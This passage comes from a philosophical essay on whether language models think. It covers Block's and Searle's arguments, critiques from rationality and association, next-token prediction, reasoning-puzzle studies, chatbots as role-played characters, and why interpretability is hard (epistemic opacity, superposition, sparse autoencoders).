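Research on memorisation supports the first part of this. Millière and Buckner report that models store some passages word for word, but have limited capacity to do so. Since models also write new sentences, they are not literally Block's machine. The second part does not follow so easily. A file-compression program exploits structure in English, such as the frequency of "the", without anything like understanding, and a pocket calculator exploits the structure of arithmetic without thinking. A model might rely on many shallow regularities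 and do well only on questions like those in its training data. Compression rules out the lookup table, but researchers have to test a model on unfamiliar problems or look inside it to find out what kind of structure it uses.

### The Chinese Room

Block's argument allows for a better program that would think. The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that no program could be good enough. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, it could output that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

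Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to those that come in, and he recognizes the characters only by their shapes. He doesn't know that some of them are a story, others are questions about it, and the ones he hands out are answers. His answers become as good as a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer following the same rules would do, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

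The man in the room resembles Bender and Koller's octopus, but Searle's argument is about programs, not about how much anyone could learn from text. He says that programs work on symbols purely by their shape, and that shape alone doesn't make a symbol mean anything to the system that uses it. If he is right, the argument also applies to a language model, even though training rather than a programmer sets its weights, because a person could work through the model's calculations too.

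Llama 70B does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a person working by hand at one step a second would need more than 4,000 years to produce a single token. Searle could reply that speed doesn't matter, but we have little experience to guide our intuitions about a process on that scale, and a man shuffling cards in a room is a misleading picture of it.

### Searle's answers to his critics

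According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on in him can. Suppose he memorised a chess program written as rules about meaningless marks. He could beat good players without knowing that he was playing chess, and an onlooker could correctly say that one of his moves protected a rook. So a man can carry out a process without being aware of everything that is true of it. But Searle is right that the systems reply alone gives no reason to think that the system understands. Its defenders need an account of understanding that the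 system satisfies. They can't just point to its good answers, since Searle is asking whether good answers are enough.

The *robot reply* puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with hamburgers as well as with other symbols. Searle notes that anyone who gives this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and the characters still mean nothing to him. An externalist about reference would object that people can refer to Peano or to beeches without knowing what connects their words to them. What the symbols are *about* may therefore depend on connections the man doesn't know about, though this doesn't show that anything in the robot *understands*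 them.

In the *brain-simulator reply*, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man running this program by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce understanding. He compares this power to photosynthesis, which depends on chemistry.

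But he doesn't say what in the brain has this power, or how we could tell. In a commentary published with Searle's article, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a speaker's neurons one by one with chips that did the same job. She would go on talking exactly as before, but if the chips lacked the special power, she would gradually stop meaning anything by what she said. Searle can accept this consequence, but it makes the power he relies on look mysterious.

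Searle also considers the objection that we know other people understand only from their behaviour. He answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He admits that if a robot behaved like a person, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind, until we learned that a formal program fully explained its behaviour. A critic can ask why that discovery should count against the robot, since we would not conclude that a person had no mind if we learned exactly how her neurons produce her speech.

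### What follows if they are right

If Block's case works, two systems could have exactly the same conversational abilities even though only one of them thinks. He says only that a thinking system's processing must have a certain "richness", which a language model's processing might have. He believed that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, even when a little person inside does the manipulating, and he thought it mattered whether the causal relations among a system's states mirror those among our mental states.

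If Searle's argument works, no such discovery about a model's program would show that the model thinks, because the same program could always run in a room where nobody understood anything. Searle still believed that machines can think. He called the brain a machine, and thought that an artificial one with the same causal powers would think too. Whether any computer chips have those powers is, by his own account, an empirical question, so his argument does not prove that a language model doesn't think.

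### Whether thought must be able to become conscious

Searle later added a more general condition in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), arguing that a state can be a thought only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. He allowed for unconscious beliefs, such as a sleeping woman's belief that Paris is the capital of France, because she could become conscious of it.

Searle argued from the fact that we always think of a thing in a particular way. Water is H₂O, but a man who has never heard of hydrogen may want water without wanting H₂O. Searle held that no facts about neurons or behaviour could by themselves make the man's state a desire for water rather than for H₂O. While the man is not conscious of his desire, there are only neurons in certain states. Searle concluded that these states amount to a desire for *water* only because they can give rise to a conscious desire for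 it.

Those who accept unconscious thought, including many cognitive scientists, reject this last step. The two desires could lead to different behavior. A desire for water would lead the man to the tap even if he knew no chemistry, while a desire for H₂O, described as such, would lead him to look for something containing hydrogen. Cognitive scientists also explain a good deal by processes that nobody can bring to consciousness. Someone who reads "The student chose the class because it was easy" knows at once that "it" means the class, but cannot observe the steps that led her to this conclusion. Searle would say that these steps are merely events in the brain, which we describe *as if* they were thoughts. His opponents answer that the steps draw on what the reader knows about students and classes, as we ordinarily expect an inference to do.

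The minimal definition of thought, as moving between judgements, does not include consciousness. To rule out unconscious thought in this sense, Searle needs the claim that facts about the brain and behaviour do not settle what a state is about. Philosophers who explain representation by causes and functions deny that claim. If Searle is right, a language model can think only if it could be conscious, whereas on their view a model that could never be conscious might still think, provided its inner states function as judgements.

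## Arguments for and against thought in language models

Block's table and Searle's room show at most that something *could* converse without thinking. A language model is neither, so anyone who says it doesn't think needs an argument about language models in particular. People have based such arguments on how models treat evidence, how developers train them, and the odd mistakes they make. Cappelen and Dever argue that language models do think, starting from the plain observation that ChatGPT answers questions.

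### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows because ChatGPT, if it thought, would have to be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb and colleagues count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if its starting beliefs entail or support its conclusion. This standard is low enough that people can meet it despite their biases.

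Suppose ChatGPT concludes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Stoljar and Zhang think that the beliefs behind this conclusion, if there were any, would be about statistical patterns among words, such as that "Paris" often follows "The Eiffel Tower is in". ChatGPT would then be inferring a fact about a tower from a fact about words, which they regard as confusing a word with what it stands for, like concluding that Paris is a small city because its name has only five letters. They allow that ChatGPT's conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences could be correct, but they don't think this helps its defenders much. It seems to help them more than Stoljar and Zhang allow, because a system that reasons correctly about words is already thinking.

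Facts about words can also be good evidence about other things. A historian who finds a bridge mentioned in hundreds of old letters has good reason to believe there was a bridge. She also believes that people seldom write about bridges that don't exist, and Stoljar and Zhang could fairly ask whether ChatGPT has any such belief. But it is not obvious that a model's beliefs would have to be about words. A person's brain receives only nerve signals, yet the person can believe that the ice is thin. Stoljar and Zhang present their argument as different from Bender and Koller's, but here it seems to need a similar claim about what a model's states can be about.

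Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that works by predicting the next word will give probabilities that don't fit together. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for another worth £1 if it doesn't. She will spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. Goldstein argues that models' preferences can be exploited in a similar way. But Stoljar and Zhang's second premise requires models to be wrong most of the time, and a thinker can be less than ideally rational without being wrong that often. Betz and Richardson trained small models on specially designed texts, and argue that these models had consistent degrees of belief and could revise them sensibly given new evidence. If they are right, language models are not irrational by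 nature, though the result may not apply to ChatGPT, which learned from very different texts.

Gottlieb and colleagues attack the first premise instead. Stoljar and Zhang had defended it by imagining a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support its conclusions. They said we should deny that it thinks rather than call it so badly irrational. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference, and that to infer is to think. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's proof still takes the pupil to have made an inference. Likewise, the lioness by the riverbed has drawn a conclusion if she expects the sand to trap the giraffe, even if she fails to notice that the sand is too shallow.

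This is right about single mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang's imaginary thinker is wrong every time. A pupil counts as having added wrongly because she usually adds correctly, or at least does something recognisable as adding. If she wrote random numerals after every sum, we wouldn't say she was bad at addition. So there may be a limit to how irrational a thinker can be, and the first premise may be true in some weak form. The argument still fails unless ChatGPT exceeds that limit, and the claim about word statistics doesn't show that it does.

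### Thinking only by association

Gottlieb and colleagues think that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, as when "Curiosity killed the" calls up "cat". They distinguish association from inference by what can change each. In an example they borrow, someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. Afterwards the smell makes him feel sick, even if he learns that somebody had poisoned that particular helping. The link may fade if he smells lutefisk many times without being ill (*extinction*), or change if lutefisk becomes linked to something pleasant (*counterconditioning*). An inference, by contrast, responds to reasons. If you concluded from the wet grass that it had rained, you will reconsider when you hear that a neighbour left the sprinkler on.

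Gottlieb and colleagues then consider the ways in which people can change what a model writes:

| Way of changing the output | Example | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model that has learned only "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" meets "sleep" in many other sentences and stops adding "furiously" | Extinction |
| Training on human ratings | Raters give low marks to "that's a stupid question", and the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
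| Changing the temperature, a setting for how randomly the software picks tokens | Answers to "Where is Paris?" become more varied | Too indirect to count, like putting electrodes in a brain |
| Chatting | A user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a response to a reason |

The last verdict, on chatting, is the surprising one, and they admit that it is the hardest case. A model that reads that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9, and they grant that this doesn't look much like association. But they argue that nobody can act on a reason without believing it. They add that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, and that chatting doesn't change the weights. On this view, the model never believes what the user says about Baltimore, so it cannot respond to that statement as a reason.

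It is doubtful that every belief must be in the weights. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could follow a conversation and respond sensibly to what he had just heard. It would be strange to say that he could not act on a reason because he would soon forget it. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, and a model might make such judgements in the temporary numbers it computes from the conversation. Also, no model whose weights stay fixed while it writes could pass their test, even if it applied a rule of logic perfectly, so the test is of little use for distinguishing between such models.

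Gottlieb and colleagues do not discuss models that developers train to reason step by step, which are the most interesting ones to test. They would presumably call it counterconditioning when developers reward these models for reaching correct answers. But a teacher may use praise and bad marks to teach long division, and the pupil still learns a procedure. How a person or machine acquired a habit of thought does not determine what kind of habit it is.

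Such a model can change course after a single sentence while working on a problem. It might write that 2,491 is prime, then divide by 47, get exactly 53, and drop the claim. The lutefisk eater can't drop his nausea this way, however good the evidence. If the model does the same with long numbers that nobody has written down before, it becomes harder to believe that it merely associates such a division with the words "not prime". A model that does this reliably seems to infer, by the ordinary test of whether reasons can change its mind, provided that the steps it writes actually produce its answer.

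### Only predicting the next token

Stoljar and Zhang's second premise is appealing partly because of a simpler idea, that a language model only predicts the next token. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that a bare model is a mathematical model of how tokens are distributed in human writing. In Shanahan's view, someone who gives it the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking how such a text is likely to continue.

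People often go from saying that a model predicts tokens to saying that it *just* predicts tokens, and conclude that it does not think. Cappelen and Dever point out that Michael Jordan's being a basketball player doesn't mean he is *just* a basketball player. A better version of the argument adds the premise that predicting tokens fully explains everything the model writes, so we don't need to mention thought. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without thought is better.

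Explaining a model's output as next-token prediction often doesn't compete with explaining it as reasoning. We can explain why a woman reached for a glass by describing her neurons or by saying that she was thirsty, and most people accept both explanations. Similarly, a network may predict the next token *by* reasoning. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction and a small exercise in logic, and text contains many such exercises. Grzankowski and colleagues think the explanations do compete in one case, when a model says that it is in pain, because the many descriptions of pain in its training data seem to account for its words without any pain.

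"It predicts tokens" is not a very good explanation either. It is equally true of a model that solves a riddle and of one that gets it wrong, so we can't use it to predict which will happen. If we suppose instead that a model can work out what other people believe, we should expect it to do well on new stories about people with false beliefs, and we can test whether it does. A sceptic can avoid this objection with a more specific claim, such as that the model matches each problem to similar ones in its training data. That is an alternative explanation to reasoning, and it predicts that the model will fail on unfamiliar problems. But to support it, the sceptic needs evidence about how models perform, and can't rely on how developers trained them.

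Chalmers compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants, and one result is that some people prove theorems. Training that rewards accurate prediction may likewise produce abilities other than matching strings of words. Chalmers goes further and argues that, if it goes on long enough, it should produce thought:

1. An algorithm that made the smallest possible error in predicting text, within certain constraints, would need deep models of the world and genuine thought.
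2. Enough optimisation of a language model would find such an algorithm.
3. Therefore, enough optimisation would produce a language model that thinks.

The first premise is plausible for some kinds of text. For example, a hospital note might list a patient's symptoms and test results and end with a diagnosis. Knowing which words doctors tend to use will help a system predict the diagnosis, but to predict it as well as possible, the system must somehow work out what is wrong with the patient.

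Chalmers lists three ways to resist the argument. The first is to hold, as Searle would, that no algorithm running on a neural network can amount to thought. The second is to say that some algorithm that does not think predicts text at least as well as any that does. Block's table would be an example if memory were unlimited, which is why the constraints matter. Even a network of limited size might do better by ignoring the hard cases, since most text consists of things like recipes and football reports, which simple patterns predict fairly well. The third is that the best algorithm might exist but be impossible to reach by adjusting weights a little at a time. This is difficult to rule out because nobody has shown that any actual model is close to the smallest possible error.

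Predicting a thinker is also different from being one. The best predictor must be able to continue the writings of people who believe that the earth is flat, but it doesn't have to agree with them. It might have excellent models of other people's thoughts and none of its own. But the distinction is less clear when the text is difficult. To predict the last line of a new proof, the predictor has to work out what follows from the lines above, because knowing how mathematicians usually write isn't enough.

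Chalmers claimed only that language models could think in principle. He said that the models of 2023 had glitches in reasoning and lacked real memory and stable goals, which might be good reasons to deny that they thought. Alternatively, he said, they might be borderline cases, as fish perhaps are.

### Puzzles that models fail

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that models trained to reason don't really do so. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes

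2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, several people and their bodyguards have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with someone else's bodyguard unless their own is present. The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and checked every move with a simulator. They also compared models that wrote out a chain of thought with similar models that did not.

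On the easiest puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less before answering, although they had room for more. Giving them a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models, solved the tower with five discs almost every time and could make about a hundred correct moves in a larger one. But it failed to get three people and their bodyguards across a river, which takes only 11 moves, and usually went wrong after about four moves.

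Some of these results were unfair to the models. Alex Lawsen wrote a short reply, partly as a joke and with help from Claude. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, and that the researchers had counted every failure to solve it against the models. He also noted that models sometimes stopped listing moves because the list was getting too long. When he asked for a program to print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one.

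The complaint about length applies to the biggest towers, but not to all the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, the solution for ten discs needs roughly 10,000, and the models had 64,000 available. Small slips are a better explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of making *m* moves without a mistake is

pᵐ.

A player who knows the method but slips once in a hundred moves will solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs 73 per cent of the time and with ten discs about once in 29,000 attempts, so we should expect a sudden collapse as discs are added. Occasional slips don't explain the river crossing, where the model went wrong almost at once. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and the most natural explanation is that the model had learned much more about it from text than about the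 river crossing. The models may also have remembered Lawsen's programs from such text, which makes the programs weaker evidence than they seem.

Grzankowski and colleagues discuss when a failure of this kind should count as evidence that a model lacks a capacity. A pupil who does well only on her own tutor's arithmetic tests may well have memorised the answers, but some failures have a better explanation than a missing capacity. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters, so the mistake had more to do with how they take in text than with how they reason.

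People also make mistakes that don't show a lack of reason. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know the ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question prompts a familiar answer too quickly.

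This comparison with people is helpful, but it doesn't excuse every mistake a model makes. A person who falls for the question about Moses will usually see the mistake as soon as someone says "Noah", and her other answers show that she can read carefully. So it matters whether a model can correct itself, how well it does on other problems that need the same ability, and how new those problems are. A story with the names changed may still be close to one in the training data. But if we require a problem to resemble nothing the model has seen, we ask more of the model than we ask of people, who also do better on familiar kinds of question.

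Cappelen and Dever warn against treating poor performance as a sign that there is no mind at all. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they think. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that human beings are mindless because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago. These examples are a good reply to anyone who concludes from a few silly mistakes that a model doesn't think at all, but they don't address the narrower claim that a model cannot do some particular thing, such as follow a rule through a long series of steps.

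Later results have weakened that narrower claim. In July 2025, a month after Apple's study appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and each required a proof several steps long. The leading models of 2026 go well beyond school competitions, and difficult mathematics is no longer a good example of what language models can't do. The sceptic can still point to failures on easy questions, such as the one about the kilogram of feathers. These failures suggest that a model's abilities are less general than those of a person who could prove the same theorems, but not that the model found the proofs without reasoning.

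### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever think that all these arguments start in the wrong place. They begin with what anyone can observe. ChatGPT tells us that Paris is the capital of France when we ask. If it has named John McDowell as the author of *The Varieties of Reference* and we point out that Gareth Evans wrote it, it admits the mistake. They then add a network of connections between one mental capacity and another:

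- Whoever understands a question in English knows what the words mean.
- Whoever reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and whoever knows something believes it.
- Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and whoever has intentions has goals.
- Whoever chooses actions to suit goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans, and is a thinker on a par with human beings. They claim that each of these connections is a reasonable step unless there is strong evidence against it, not that it holds by definition. They answer the objection that nobody knows what goes on inside a language model by arguing that people discovered that other people had minds long before anyone could examine a brain.

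The steps are mostly reasonable, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first observation. "ChatGPT answered" could mean only that it produced the words an informed person would have produced. Everyone can accept that, but it doesn't lead to the conclusion that ChatGPT has beliefs. The phrase could also mean that ChatGPT told us something, which does lead to that conclusion, but a sceptic will say we haven't observed this. Cappelen and Dever would reply that we don't usually divide our observations of people in this way. But we know that other people, unlike language models, are made much as we are.

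Grzankowski and colleagues defend the more cautious view that our tendency to talk of what a model believes or wants gives us some reason to think it has beliefs and desires, though other evidence can outweigh that reason. The reason is stronger for mental states that don't require much of the model. On one theory, for example, to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it and guides behaviour in the way beliefs do. A model might have beliefs in this sense without being conscious. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) chose the theory most favourable to the claim that models have beliefs and intentions, and still concluded that they have only a limited range of mental states.

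### The speaker as a character

Even if there is thought behind a chatbot's answers, it may not belong to the "I" who gives them. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument about consciousness in *The Atlantic* in June 2026. He imagines asking a model for a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, as Toohey (2026) reports in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. Nobody would think the two men had come to life. Chiang argues that nothing important changes if we ask instead for a conversation between a user and a helpful chatbot, and a person types the user's lines. The user is still talking to "a character precisely as fictional as the Julius Caesar or Genghis Khan characters."

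Shanahan had made a related distinction in 2022 between the bare model and the larger system in which developers place it. Software in that system turns the model into a chatbot by giving it a transcript in which the next speaker is an assistant. In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role.

Role-play is a serious difficulty for Cappelen and Dever. If a user tells ChatGPT to speak as a medieval monk, it will say that the sun goes round the earth. We should not infer that ChatGPT believes this, just as we should not infer that an actor believes his lines. When ChatGPT says in its usual voice that the earth goes round the sun, we need some reason to treat this as its own opinion and not as part of another role. One possible reason is that developers have trained the usual voice to be accurate and consistent, whereas the monk appears only on request.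 But consistency does not show belief, since an actor can play the same part for many years and still be acting.

It doesn't follow that there is no thought. A novelist thinks when writing about Caesar, even though the character doesn't. If a model writes a scene in which Caesar escapes from Genghis Khan by a clever and original trick, somebody or something other than Caesar had to work out the trick. Chiang says that being open to the possibility that a language model is conscious is like being open to the possibility that Microsoft Word is. Whether or not this comparison works for consciousness, it is a poor one for thought, because Word doesn't choose the words its users write.

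Chiang also thinks that a conscious program would need a body. In a passage quoted in Berenson's *On the myth of AI consciousness*, he says that a program without one "could have no desires or emotions". Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they're talking about on A.I. consciousness* objects that Chiang never explains what consciousness is, and that until he does, facts about how chatbots work can't settle whether they are conscious. Those facts can't settle whether chatbots think without a definition of thought either, but a minimal one is available. By that definition, which doesn't mention bodies or desires, a system thinks if something in it makes judgements and moves between them.

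If language models think, the thinker is probably the process of running the model on one particular text. This process takes time, each step depends on the earlier ones, and it can include working something out. The weights by themselves are not a good candidate, because thinking is something that happens and a file on a disk does nothing. The same weights may also be producing thousands of conversations at once, with a monk as the character in one and an astronomer in another. They are more like a memory or a set of skills than a thinker. The character is not a good candidate either, for Chiang's reason. The process would still be an unfamiliar sort of thinker, since it may end when the user closes the window, and anyone with a copy of the text and the weights can restart it or continue it in two different ways.

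Shanahan and his colleagues used the game of twenty questions to show how strange this is. A person who plays it chooses an object and keeps it in mind. A chatbot may say that it has chosen one, but if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. In that case it never had a particular object in mind, although the character said it did. A model that writes a chain of thought could first write "a teapot", and if the software keeps those words in the text, its later answers can depend on them. The character's claim to be thinking of something would then be true, or at least as true as it would be of a forgetful person who had written the word down.

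## What it means that builders cannot explain a model

When a model writes that 2,491 is not prime, it may have worked this out, or it may only have copied the form of similar calculations. Many of the people who make these models admit that they don't know which. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work." When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose some words over others or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Amodei likes a remark by his co-founder Chris Olah that people grow these systems more than they build them.

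Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, disagreed with such claims in a 2023 blog post for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. "We know exactly how deep learning works," she wrote. She called a neural network a white box rather than a black box, since every operation in it is open to inspection.

Builders can specify a model completely and still be unable to explain its behavior. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) points out that a network consists entirely of mathematics and code. Its equations can't misdescribe it the way a physicist's equations might misdescribe a planet, because the network is those equations. Researchers still have only a limited understanding of how or why networks work, which Nguyen attributes largely to the difficulty of making sense of the equations.

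Suppose a model tells a user that the mushroom she has described is poisonous. An engineer can list every multiplication that led to this answer, but usually can't tell from the list whether the model connected the white gills in the description with a particular deadly species or calls every wild mushroom poisonous. The engineer lacks an explanation that a person could follow and use to predict what the model would have answered if the description had been different.

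### Opaque to whom, and when

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of this kind of ignorance in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, every element of the process that matters for knowing or justifying its result. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if, because of the kind of creature they are, they could never know all of those elements.

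The definition makes opacity relative to a person. A chatbot may be opaque to a customer because its maker keeps the weights secret, and to a journalist because she can't read computer code. The engineers have the weights and can read the code, so it is opaque to them for a different reason. Opacity is also relative to a time, so a system can stop being opaque without changing. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the people trying to understand them. Humphreys's definition covers both, because what X can know depends on X and on the process.

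This definition is strict, since a single unknown element makes a process opaque. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits language models better. An engineer who knows that a model ignores the colour of the mushroom knows more than one who doesn't, even if both know almost nothing else about the model.

What counts as relevant also varies. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs to see and another finds too trivial to mention. He considers most simulations essentially opaque because no human could examine every step of the calculation. If the relevant elements of a language model are its individual multiplications, it is essentially opaque to us for the same reason. But someone who wonders why the model called the mushroom poisonous is unlikely to want to check its multiplications. Humphreys quotes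 the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that a computer record of how every molecule in a glass of water moved would be a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. If the relevant elements of a model are larger patterns like these, its opacity may be only temporary.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened in one particular run, including the data and hardware used.

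Each can be missing when the others are present. Cosmologists found errors in their code only when they compared the results of two software packages that were supposed to calculate the same thing. They knew the intended algorithm, but not that the code departed from it. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can change stored data, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

With a neural network there are two algorithms to know about, the one that adjusts the weights during training and the one that the trained network carries out. Creel's distinctions apply to a language model in this way:

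| What someone might know | What it is in a language model | Whether the developers know it |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | The rule for shifting each weight to reduce the loss | Yes, because people wrote it |
| The learned algorithm | The procedure by which the trained network gets from a question to an answer | For the most part, no |
| How the code works | How the program multiplies and adds the numbers | Yes |
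| How the weights carry out the learned algorithm | What each weight contributes to an answer | For the most part, no |
| One run | The text, settings, hardware and intermediate numbers behind a single reply | They can record all of it |

The last row matters when a model gives different answers to the same question. The software may have picked different tokens at random, or the chips may have added the same numbers in a different order and rounded them differently. An engineer with a full record of both runs can find out which happened. She still can't say why the learned algorithm made both answers likely.

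Creel thinks Humphreys put too much weight on the speed of computers. A program can record a fast calculation for people to read later. But even someone who lived long enough to read the whole record might not understand how the steps together produced the result. So Hill is right that we know how deep learning works as far as the learning algorithm, the code and potentially any given run are concerned, and Amodei is right about the learned algorithm.

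### How a network learns and what it has learned

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises another distinction, drawn by the philosopher Florian Boge, between not knowing *how* a network learns and not knowing *what* it has learned. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) mentions a well-known example of the second, an image classifier that came to treat snow as the sign of a wolf because the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow. Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues, who reported the case in 2016, had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. Someone could fully understand the training procedure and still not know that the classifier relied on snow.

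A network can also learn useful information that its builders did not calculate for it. In 2014 Pierre Baldi, Peter Sadowski and Daniel Whiteson trained networks to spot signs of new particles in simulated collisions. Physicists usually help such programs by calculating informative quantities for them, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. The deep networks did nearly as well without this help, and the researchers concluded that the networks were finding the same information in the raw measurements. They inferred this from the networks' performance, which does not show how the networks represented the information.

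Developers of a language model are ignorant of two things. The first is how training on trillions of words gave the weights their particular values. They know the rule that produced each small change, but they usually can't say, for example, which documents made the model good at chess notation. The second is which patterns in that text the model now relies on. Knowing this would do more to settle whether the model reasons, because the same training procedure could produce a model that has learned to divide or one that has learned what divisions usually look like.

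### Why the weights are hard to read

It would be much easier to find out what a network has learned if each of its units stood for one thing. Some units in networks that recognise images come close. Amodei describes a car detector that activates when other units detect wheels below a car's body. His colleagues found a few units like this in language models, but most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. They call the cause *superposition*. The network represents each feature as a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. This lets the network represent more features than it has units.

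Suppose that a network has only two units but has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about law and whether it is about football. It can give each feature a direction on a flat page, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- law: (−0.5, 0.87)
- football: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activity of each of the two units by the feature's number for that unit and adding the products. A French text about cookery sets the units to (1, 0), which gives a reading of 1 for French and −0.5 each for law and football. If the network treats negative readings as zero, as many networks do, the readings for law and football become 0 and all three are correct.

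For a French text about law, the network adds two of the patterns together, which sets the units to (0.5, 0.87). French and law each get a reading of 0.5, so the network can still detect both, though less clearly. If the text is in French and about both law and football, the three patterns cancel out to (0, 0), and the network detects nothing. The arrangement therefore works as long as few features are present at once, which is usually the case because most possible features are absent from most texts.

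Large networks can represent far more features than this. On a flat page, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, and with *n* units, only *n* directions can all be at right angles. But when *n* is in the thousands, an enormous number of directions can be *nearly* at right angles to one another, so their readings barely interfere.

In the example, French raises the first unit's activity, and law and football both lower it, so the unit doesn't stand for any single idea. A weight doesn't either, because it affects every feature that passes through its units. Demichelis says that a value of 0.42 at neuron 456 means nothing to us, and in a network with superposition it may mean nothing on its own.

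The best-known method for separating the patterns is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. Amodei reports that his colleagues used it to find more than 30 million of these patterns, called features, in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

The number of features researchers find depends partly on their own choices. A short list might contain a single feature for dogs, while a longer one might contain separate features for terriers and guide dogs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report that researchers have no principled way to decide which list is correct, and doubt that any one list has to be. Biologists can study cells, organs or whole animals, and none of these is the only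 real way to divide up a living thing. This is a good reason to doubt that a network must have exactly one correct description. Some descriptions can still be wrong, because a proposed feature can fail to predict what happens when researchers change it.

### A small network that learned to add

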